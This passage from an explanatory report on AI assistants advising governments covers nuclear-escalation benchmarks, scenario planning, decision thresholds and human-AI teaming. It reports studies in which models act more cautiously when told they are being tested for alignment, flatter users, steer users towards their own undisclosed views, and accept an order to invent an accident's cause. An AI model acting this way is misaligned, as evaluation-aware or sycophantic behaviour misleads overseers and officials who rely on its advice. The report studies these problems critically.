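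In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers; both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. A model's behaviour on one subject was a poor guide to its behaviour on others. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

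Asking the same model again often changed its recommendation. All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an official who asked only once would not have known.

The models' answers depended more on which country was deciding than on how the scenario was worded. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines, but the benchmark has no correct answers to check against. To test the effect of wording, the researchers added a sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic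 nuclear strike. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The change was not statistically significant for the other five models.

Other experiments have found larger effects from small changes. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked models to advise a country that was already winning whether to destroy a non-nuclear opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. The language the model reasons in seems to matter most. When the prompt was in English, the model recommended a launch in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and in 37% if told to reason in Japanese. Four other models recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs whatever the language.

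Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 language models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 21, but it fell to 7 when the prompt included a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success was the biggest influence for 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian deaths were the biggest influence for 12 with it. A ministry that mentions a safety test in its prompt may therefore learn little about the advice it will get in a real crisis.

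Users can turn this sensitivity to their advantage. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of Rivera's wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling the model, in fewer than 50 words, to think about de-escalation first cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. And if such a short instruction can halve escalation, a careless or hawkish one might well increase it.

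### From playing a leader to advising one

A model playing a president in a contest for territory may be writing a character, as a novelist would, so these results don't necessarily show that AI advisers would push governments towards nuclear war. The same model might set out the risks and recommend caution if asked for advice.

The benchmark gives this some support, since models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, while 95% of Payne's games included it. But the contrast is smaller than it looks, because Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides, and a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to it in nearly half of the games. The two studies also used mostly different models and offered them different actions.

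Touchent's result supports the worrying interpretation, because those models were explicitly advisers. However, real leaders would seldom ask for advice on the terms set in the prompt. It left out civilians, said that the leadership expected to win, and guaranteed that launching would bring victory without retaliation.

An AI adviser could also do harm without recommending anything extreme. If the models' reluctance to concede in Payne's games carries over to lists of options, a minister could receive five ways to apply pressure and no compromise. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily offer nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal. But in their own tests, models could suggest a compromise when the format allowed one. When allowed to reject the listed options on arms control, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions.

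Models may also be too mild for some roles. Solopova and colleagues found that the models' justifications for their choices mostly appealed to stability and cooperation, and included little reasoning about adversaries. If a model made Iran's naval commanders too cooperative, sending escorts would look safer than it is.

None of these studies tests the same model in the same crisis as both leader and adviser, which would be the obvious comparison. On present evidence, the reassuring reading is more plausible when the question is whether a model would recommend nuclear use in an ordinary consultation, but the models' inconsistent answers are a problem on either reading. An assistant that explores options should ask each question several times and in several wordings, and report when the answers disagree. It should also check that its list of options includes at least one concession and one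 option that buys time.

### People in the room

A reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* with experience of scenario planning objected that most of the benefit of such planning comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future for a while, and that people may never read the report they produce. Automating the exercise could weaken decision-makers' own skill at imagining futures and make future generations feel more remote to them. It could also narrow the options, because people who know things that nobody has written down would no longer take part.

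Epstein cites a study in which 16 specialists in crisis exercises agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and the discussion afterwards matter most, but declined to call realism essential. These are the views of people who run exercises, so they don't prove that exercises improve decisions. COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that they do. Axios points out that many reports and wargames had warned of such a pandemic, yet countries still failed to anticipate it and respond.

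One way to keep the discussion and unwritten knowledge that a workshop provides is to use AI inside it. Officials would play their own government and argue about what to do, while models played the actors nobody in the room knows well. A referee model could propose each ruling with its reasons, and a human facilitator could overrule it. Afterwards, the tool could replay the exercise's turning points a few hundred times and report the branches nobody had considered. This would still require holding a workshop. When a question needs an answer within hours, or is too minor to justify a workshop, the choice may be between an automated scenario and none.

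If officials see the model's four scenarios first, they may spend the meeting discussing only those, so they could write down their own options before seeing the model's. If the final list never contains anything the model missed, the officials are probably no longer contributing much.

### Tying scenarios to questions

Scenarios are hard to learn from because nobody can score a story for accuracy. To address this, RAND and Metaculus propose integrated strategic forecasting, which uses scenarios to decide what to forecast and then uses the forecasts to update the scenarios.

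The organisers first agree with the decision-makers on the topic, aims and timetable. They then develop scenarios in the usual way and break each one down into drivers, meaning the forces behind it, and signals, meaning events that would suggest it was coming true. They turn the signals into questions with clear answers, keep those whose answers would be most informative, and arrange them on a map that shows which driver each belongs to. As forecasts change, the organisers update the scenarios with the new probabilities and the reasons for them. If an answer surprises them, they re-examine the assumptions. Finally, they brief the decision-makers and repeat the process in step with the organisation's planning cycle.

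Suppose the ministry has two scenarios for the Strait of Hormuz, a slow reopening at 70% and renewed war at 30%. One signal is that insurers stop covering ships in the strait by 1 August. If forecasters give that a 10% chance under the reopening scenario and 60% under the war scenario, a withdrawal of cover would raise the probability of renewed war to 72%, and its absence would lower it to 16%. The 10% and 60% figures are conditional forecasts, which have been harder for AI systems than plain ones, so people should check them.

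This gives a ministry a way to notice that its scenarios have gone wrong. If several signals turn out in ways that no scenario made likely, the real situation is probably one that nobody described. RAND and Metaculus present the method as exploratory. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* similarly recommends that intelligence analysts add forecasting to their existing methods, including scenario planning.

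Forecasting and updating continue long after a workshop ends, and someone has to pay for them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which developed the method with Metaculus, has closed. RAND's archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts, but only 298 scored questions in seven seasons. AI forecasters could update forecasts on that many questions every morning, leaving people to choose the signals and decide when a scenario needs rewriting.

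## Turning an assessment into advice on a decision

A minister who knows the probability of a disaster still has to judge whether it is high enough to act on. Suppose one forecast gives a dam a 3% chance of failing this year and another gives it 0.5%. Whether the minister should make the same choice in both cases depends on what a precaution would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Someone in a hurry might overlook this and treat the forecasts alike because both numbers are small.

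Say the ministry can keep the reservoir low for the year, at a cost of $1 million in lost electricity. If the dam failed with the reservoir full, the damage would come to $200 million, and keeping the water low would halve that. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss, r the fraction of the loss that the precaution removes, and p the probability of failure. The expected cost of a choice is its average cost over many similar cases. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL, and acting has one of C + p(1 − r)L, so acting is cheaper when

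p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which here is 1 / (0.5 × 200), or 1%. At 3%, lowering the water has an expected cost of $4 million, against $6 million for doing nothing. At 0.5%, it costs $1.5 million against $1 million. The two forecasts therefore lead to opposite choices, although their Brier scores barely differ.

Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, C/L, which assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses this ratio to judge forecasts by how much they save users with different thresholds, compared with what a perfect forecast would have saved. A ministry could score its assistant the same way, so that errors count only when they change a decision.

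### Act now, check first or keep the option open

Often the ministry could also wait. Suppose divers can inspect the dam next month and establish for certain whether it will fail. Waiting saves the $1 million in the 97% of cases where the dam is sound, but lowering the water later, closer to the spring floods, does less good. If the delay cuts r from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

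0.03 × (1 + 0.7 × 200) = 4.23

Acting now costs 4, which is less than waiting, so the ministry should act now. If the delay cuts r only to 0.4, waiting costs 3.63 and the ministry should check first. The two choices cost the same when r falls to about 0.34. So an assistant has to estimate how quickly a precaution loses its value, as well as how likely the disaster is.

The choice also depends on how reliable the divers' check is. If they missed one failing dam in five, waiting would cost 4.10 even with r at 0.4, and acting now would again be slightly better.

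The ministry might also pay to preserve its ability to act later, for example by hiring pumps that could empty the reservoir quickly after the inspection. If the pumps kept r at 0.5, waiting would cost $3.03 million plus the price of the pumps. If the delay would cut r to 0.3 without the pumps, they are worth hiring for up to $970,000.

The best advice also changes with the forecast. If the inspection is decisive but costs $200,000, and the delay cuts r to 0.4, the cheapest choices are:

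| Chance that the dam fails | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Carry on as normal |
| 0.25% to 3.8% | Check first |
| Above 3.8% | Lower the water now |

Asking the minister a question is also a check, and it takes the minister's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an assistant ask only when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the effort of answering. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark for this skill, in which an agent gets incomplete records and can question someone who has the missing facts. A solver calculates how much each fact could change the best plan. Some facts make no difference, so the benchmark can detect an agent that asks about everything.

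The form of the available evidence can also hide what matters. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes between acquiring evidence, transforming it, and probing a system to see how it responds. For the dam, an assistant could request the last inspection report, plot leakage against water level, or suggest lowering the water by a metre to see whether the leak slows.

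### Whether models apply the threshold

Small models often break this rule. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six of them for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then told the models how bad each kind of mistake would be and asked for a decision. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Changing only the stakes also moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain.

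The researchers sometimes replaced a cost with an irrelevant detail, such as how the intervention takes 45 minutes. The models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. For five of the six models, the best arrangement had one trained model check that no costs were missing and another make the decision. It got 88–99% of cases entirely right.

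Stronger models do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, told models to act when the probability exceeded a given threshold, between 5% and 33%. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the thresholds it was given, while weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was worded as a bet. None of these thresholds was as low as the dam's 1%, though. A cautious design would have the model estimate p, C, L and r, leave the arithmetic to ordinary software, and show the minister all four numbers.

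### Where expected cost is disputed

Expected cost is an average over many cases, but a country may face a particular catastrophe only once. If the dam's failure would cost $20 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.01%. There is no agreed figure for a loss such as human extinction. Some people conclude that even a tiny risk of such a loss justifies a large precaution. Others reply that anyone could then justify any precaution by naming a big enough loss.

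The reply is strongest when the precaution is itself irreversible. A first strike on a country that seems about to attack, for example, would count as a precaution under the formula. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because it prevents people from using what they learn later. An assistant should therefore say which options the minister could reverse, and by when, including the option of waiting, which can also be irreversible.

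Sometimes nobody can give a single probability. Suppose engineers put the dam's chance of failure between 0.1% and 1.2%. A minister who goes by the midpoint, 0.65%, would leave the water high because that is below the threshold. One who plans for the worst plausible probability, 1.2%, would lower it. Decision theorists disagree about which rule is right, so the assistant should report that the advice depends on which rule the minister uses.

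L may also include a monetary value for human lives, and the farmers who lose their water may not be the people who live below the dam. An assistant can avoid settling such questions by calculating how large the loss from a failure would have to be for lowering the water to be worthwhile. That threshold is C/(rp), which is about $67 million at 3% and $400 million at 0.5%. The minister then only has to judge whether the loss would be above or below the threshold, and can see who would bear the burden of the precaution.

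### Challenging a plan

A calculation like this can be correct and still mislead if the plan rests on something false. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes that an assistant keep a list of the premises behind each decision, with the evidence for each one and its status. A premise starts as a draft, can become contested, and ends up either committed, meaning that the evidence meets the expert's standard, or rejected. For a plan to leave the reservoir full until the divers report, the list might look like this:

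| Premise | Status | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The leak has not grown since last year | Established | A weekly reading above last year's highest |
| The valves can lower the water within a week | Assumed | A slow or failed test opening |
| Divers can see the kind of damage that causes failure | Contested, because one engineer suspects erosion inside the dam | Soil in the leaking water |

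Jain calls a premise load-bearing if the decision depends on whether it is true. An assistant should not present a consequential step as justified until every load-bearing premise is established, unless the person in charge overrides this rule and the system records the risk. In this case, the assistant would not support waiting and would suggest testing the leaking water for soil, which is faster than the inspection.

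The right response depends on what kind of premise has failed. People need to rethink a failed goal, investigate when a belief about causes fails, and agree on a new standard of evidence when the old one fails. Jain gives the example of a physics teacher who accepts high scores on routine exercises as proof that a student understands Newton's third law. The student scores 85% but can't explain why the forces are equal. More exercises wouldn't reveal the problem, because the teacher is relying on the wrong kind of evidence.

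A minister would soon lose patience with constant objections, so the assistant should question a premise only when the answer could change the decision and is worth the time. It then shows a short extract with the premise, the evidence against it, what would change if it were false, and one or two ways forward. Jain wants the full record kept outside the model, where ordinary software enforces the rules. The record shows what people relied on at the time, whereas a model can write persuasive reasons for almost any decision afterwards.

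Jain's proposal is untested, and it favours delay if people treat inaction as the safe default. In February 2020, most governments were waiting, and a rule that held back only active measures would have helped them keep waiting. The case for waiting should therefore have its own list of premises, such as "there is still time to act in March", and there should be a deadline after which the minister decides even if some premises are still contested.

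Models do not reliably challenge flawed instructions unprompted. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 or earlier on three such instructions. One set a target of 100 users in the first month for a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide, and called that broad adoption. Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected to this. DeepSeek 3.2 also accepted the other two, an arithmetically impossible sales target and an order to invent the cause of an accident. Each kind of flaw was tested with only one scenario, so the results are little evidence of how the models rank. The more useful finding is that advice on 30 deliberately ambiguous business scenarios improved when experts answered clarifying questions first, most of all in keeping to the stated constraints.

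### When the assistant agrees too readily

A model may accept a bad premise because of sycophancy, its tendency to agree with its user rather than correct them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models also took the user's side in 51% of online disputes where other readers judged the user to be in the wrong.

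Small changes in wording affect how often AI models agree with a user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions to 106 models and allowed only yes-or-no answers. Many newer models resist an obvious request for agreement, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Replacing "right?" with the more tentative "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points, although some of that may be because "maybe" is a weaker claim. A minister who mentions a preferred option in passing may therefore get less scrutiny than one who openly asks for support.

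Other models push users towards a different answer. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose sides on 220 contested questions, then asked for advice as a user who leaned one way or the other. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 tended to argue for the side it had chosen earlier, and two reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Across all topics, when models discussed a question as a hypothetical, they criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies if it conflicted with their earlier choice and in 16% if it matched. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had its own view. Two ministries with the same facts could get different advice because they bought different models.

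The effect on decisions may be smaller than these figures suggest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices, with or without an AI chat. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together and became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

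This is compatible with the harm that Cheng and colleagues found in experiments with about 1,600 people, where sycophantic replies made users surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. That study compared sycophantic AI with blunter AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI with no AI, so flattering advice can be better than none and still worse than frank advice. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that making the AI more sycophantic weakened the benefit. Their participants had little pride invested in their first leanings, unlike a minister who has already announced a plan.

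### Remedies

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made some models worse. Training can help, but it can also make a model less responsive to evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguished between giving in to bare disagreement and changing an answer because of new evidence. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, it gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown good evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence reduced this tradeoff but did not remove it.

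*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models separately for resisting pressure and for following evidence, among other things. This cut one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test that used forms of pressure absent from training. An organisation buying an assistant should test both abilities. It can tell the assistant that a forecast is wrong without giving a reason, then show it a genuine new report, and check that only the report changes the forecast.

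Staff can take some precautions that need no training. They can ask the question neutrally, without saying which option the minister prefers. They can also ask for the strongest case for each option in separate conversations, since all six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked. Even the case for a weak option will read well, so the evidence behind each case matters more than how convincing it sounds.

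### A brief for someone with minutes to read it

A brief should let a leader see the advice, question it and know when it will expire. For the dam, assuming that waiting would cut r to 0.3, it could be this short:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Advice** | Lower the reservoir now. Waiting for the divers would cost about $230,000 more on average. |
| **Probability** | 3% chance of failure this year. Lowering the water now is the cheapest choice above about 2.4%. |
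| **Reasons** | Dams of this age and design fail more often once they leak, and heavy rain is likely in April. |
| **Strongest dissent** | The dam's chief engineer says 0.5%, because the leak has been steady for a year. At that figure, we should leave the water high until the divers report. |
| **Unknown** | Whether water is carrying soil out of the dam. Nobody has tested for it. |
| **Look again** | When the soil test arrives on Friday, or at once if the leak grows. |

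The probability should be stated as a number because a phrase can be too broad to guide the decision. On the Probability Yardstick, the standard scale of phrases used by British intelligence analysts, "remote chance" covers everything up to about 5%. That includes both 3% and 0.5%, which call for opposite choices. Putting the threshold next to the forecast also means the reader doesn't have to decide whether 3% is a lot.

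A forecast of 3% might rest on decades of records or on one engineer's guess, so British analysts rate their confidence in the evidence separately from the likelihood of the event. The brief can do the same in a few words, such as "low confidence: based on four similar dams", and give the plausible range if it crosses the threshold.

The dissent should come from a person who holds the dissenting view or from a forecast that differed from the assessment. If the assistant wrote it as an exercise, the brief should label it as one. The brief should also state what follows if the dissent is right, as the example does, because a disagreement that would not change the decision can go in an annex.

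The most direct evidence on what officials want from such briefs comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. In an exercise for the study, 16 senior officials responded to invented AI findings about a threat to an election. Some wanted details of how the system had been trained and tested, while others could not follow that discussion and dropped out of parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

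Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend that the main text make sense to someone with no technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance available on request. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to the model's accuracy and its past consistency, combine those into one rating, and use that rating when choosing the wording of the assessment. The officials also wanted an expert in the room, so the study suggests short optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings.

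The officials trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were willing to start an investigation based on its findings, but not to take high-stakes action on those findings alone. These views date from January 2024, and the study predicted that officials would demand less reassurance as AI became more familiar. The study measured what made officials comfortable, which may differ from what helps them decide well.

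The last line of the brief should follow from the threshold. The threshold here is 2.4%, rather than the 1% worked out earlier, because the ministry can also wait for the divers. If p is the probability that the dam is going to fail, waiting costs an average of 141p million dollars and acting now costs 1 + 100p million, so waiting is cheaper when p is below 1/41. A reassuring soil test result would bring the forecast down from 3% to that level if it were only about a quarter more likely for a sound dam than for one that is going to fail. Even a fairly weak test could therefore change the advice from lowering the water now to waiting for the divers, and the assistant can tell the minister so in advance.

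## How people use the advice

If the soil test at the dam is reassuring and the assistant cuts its forecast to 2%, the minister can accept that figure, raise it because the leak still seems worrying, or ignore it. An organisation that buys an assistant therefore needs to know whether people decide better with its advice than without it, and whether people with its advice decide better than the assistant would alone. Research gives different answers to these two questions.

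Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

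The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. In those tasks, people and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. In tasks such as writing or making images, they scored 0.19 above it, though a gain of that size could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that people can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and then the person did too, so the person mainly had to judge when to trust the AI.

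People who are bad at a task also seem to be bad at judging when to rely on an AI's advice. In one experiment, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and the combination reached 90%. Across all the experiments, combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task than the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better.

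*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), a well-known forecasting experiment, seems more encouraging. In it, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. People with an assistant built on GPT-4-Turbo made errors 24–28% smaller than those of a control group, which had a weaker model instructed not to forecast. These percentages don't compare assisted people with the AI alone, so the result is compatible with the meta-analysis, which also found that AI helps people.

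The experiment also included an assistant that the researchers had told to be overconfident and to ignore base rates. Its forecast for the refugee question was 471% too high, yet people who used it did as well overall as those with the good assistant. One question, about Bitcoin's computing power, strongly influenced this result. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment does not establish why accuracy rose. People may have rejected absurd numbers and still benefited from talking the question through.

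### Experiments with newer models

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) finds that people working with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fall 0.35 short of whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone. AI agents found and read the studies, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. The same team's earlier meta-analysis also found a loss from combining people and AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022–23 experiments in that meta-analysis showed no overall effect in either direction, which suggested that the loss was disappearing.

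Only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, allow the second comparison, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to 0.20. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that developers have since replaced.

Some people working with an AI do better than the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, the people got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough to exceed the model's own score. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not answer by itself.

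These people could talk to the model. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people read an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. In that experiment, people with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation gives people a chance to find a mistake by asking questions, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments also used different tasks and systems.

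*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports the test closest to how a ministry would use an assistant, a small pilot with live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Ming gave some participants one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro, and afterwards sorted these participants by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
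|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model beat the best models alone, which scored 0.046. The nine who used it to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The groups were small and participants worked in teams of three, so a few unusual teams could produce either result. People who reason well may also be more likely to choose to reason with the model, so the table doesn't show that anyone could learn to do it. Cognitive ability did not predict who did well with AI, but the ability to take another's perspective did. Riedl and Weidmann similarly found that people who were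 better at working out what information the AI had got more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

When an AI predicts much better than people do, even a good human partner may add little. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had models and people, including 346 managers and three trained investors, predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best person, and no human–AI team beat the best model.

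Newer models have not removed the problem that the 2024 analysis found, and they may have made it more common. As AI improves, a person's adjustments to its advice help in fewer decisions and hurt in more.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice, right or wrong at random, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

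People who knew almost nothing about AI switched their answer after 20% of AI recommendations. The rate was 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a tool but not enough to recognise its limits. The advice could be right, so switching was not always a mistake, and these rates measure reliance more directly than error.

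People also switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points. This is limited evidence about time pressure, because difficulty also depended on how much of the aircraft people could see. Real cases suggest that habit matters as much as time pressure. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missile systems killed three people after the automated tracking and identification failed. Horowitz and Kahn note that the operators' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

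Military training may help people reject wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so three more years of using AI could explain part of the gap.

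People also ignore good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes incident as an example, because the crew acted against what the ship's computer showed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted the AI when it was right.

Kahn and colleagues go further and conclude that rejecting correct advice is far more common than accepting wrong advice. They report that it happened in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's. These figures are probably too high, because the paper seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds and AI gave the advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 the paper counts. The older advice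 experiment gives a better idea of the combined effect of both errors. Its participants achieved only 21–38% of the gain they would have made by always knowing whether to keep their own answer or take the AI's.

### Why people misjudge the advice

A well-written explanation can make advice more convincing without making it more accurate. Jain argues that fluent answers hide the assumptions a decision depends on and leave the expert to find them. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well they and the AI performed together. The 2026 analysis, however, found that AI help improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when the AI explained itself. That might only be because explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is usually better than they are, in which case they would also follow its mistakes.

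An assistant's estimate can also anchor people's own estimates. An official who would have put the risk at 5% might settle on 2% after seeing the assistant's 1%, and believe that 2% was an independent judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. AI advice can mislead experts too. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

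The hardest problem is knowing which cases the assistant handles badly. Suppose an assistant classifies 90% of ordinary alarms correctly but only 40% of unusual ones, and one alarm in ten is unusual. Its overall accuracy is 85%. An official who is right 70% of the time on both kinds could raise overall accuracy to 88% by taking over only the unusual alarms. If the official can't tell them apart and overrules the assistant on a random fifth of alarms, overall accuracy falls to 82%.

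Unusual cases may be hard to recognize. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) describe models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. They warn that operators do not always notice when a model's predictions get worse. A chat assistant makes this harder because it will attempt almost anything, which tempts people to use it for tasks nobody has tested it on.

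Finally, people may lose skills they no longer use. Someone who never makes forecasts can't learn how good theirs are, and after a few years may be unable to recognise a bad one. The evidence for this is thinner. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results don't establish how working with AI affects skills over time, though they cite a 2025 study of high-school mathematics in which AI without safeguards could harm learning. In Ming's pilot, brain recordings suggested that people who copied the model's answers made about 43% less mental effort, but the pilot had only seven volunteers and used a disputed measure of effort. Harford also points to research by Philip Tetlock and others, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments makes people less politically polarised, presumably because forecasting well requires an open mind. Officials who only read the assistant's forecasts would miss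 that benefit.

### Remedies

Training with deliberate mistakes has some of the best support, although the evidence is indirect. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If an assistant is wrong once in fifty cases and an analyst handles ten cases a week, the analyst meets a real error about every five weeks, which is too rare to keep them alert. A supervisor could plant one wrong answer every week, reveal it before anyone acts on it, and record how many the analyst catches. The supervisor should also mix in surprising answers that are correct, or analysts will learn to reject anything unexpected. This matters because the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public but showed no sign of making better use of right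 advice.

Dividing the work between people and AI also looks promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis had just three experiments that fixed the division in advance. Their gain could have been due to chance. For the dam, engineers could judge whether the inspection records are reliable while the assistant calculates the base rate. Each would then do what it does better than the other, and nobody would have to choose between two complete answers.

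Writing down an estimate before seeing the assistant's takes little effort and prevents people from anchoring on the assistant's estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will use that estimate well. All of Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered before they saw the advice, and many still followed it when it was wrong. Ming's worst forecasters also started with their own guess, then used the model to confirm it. It may be better to write down the estimate and the reasons for it, then ask the assistant for the strongest evidence against them.

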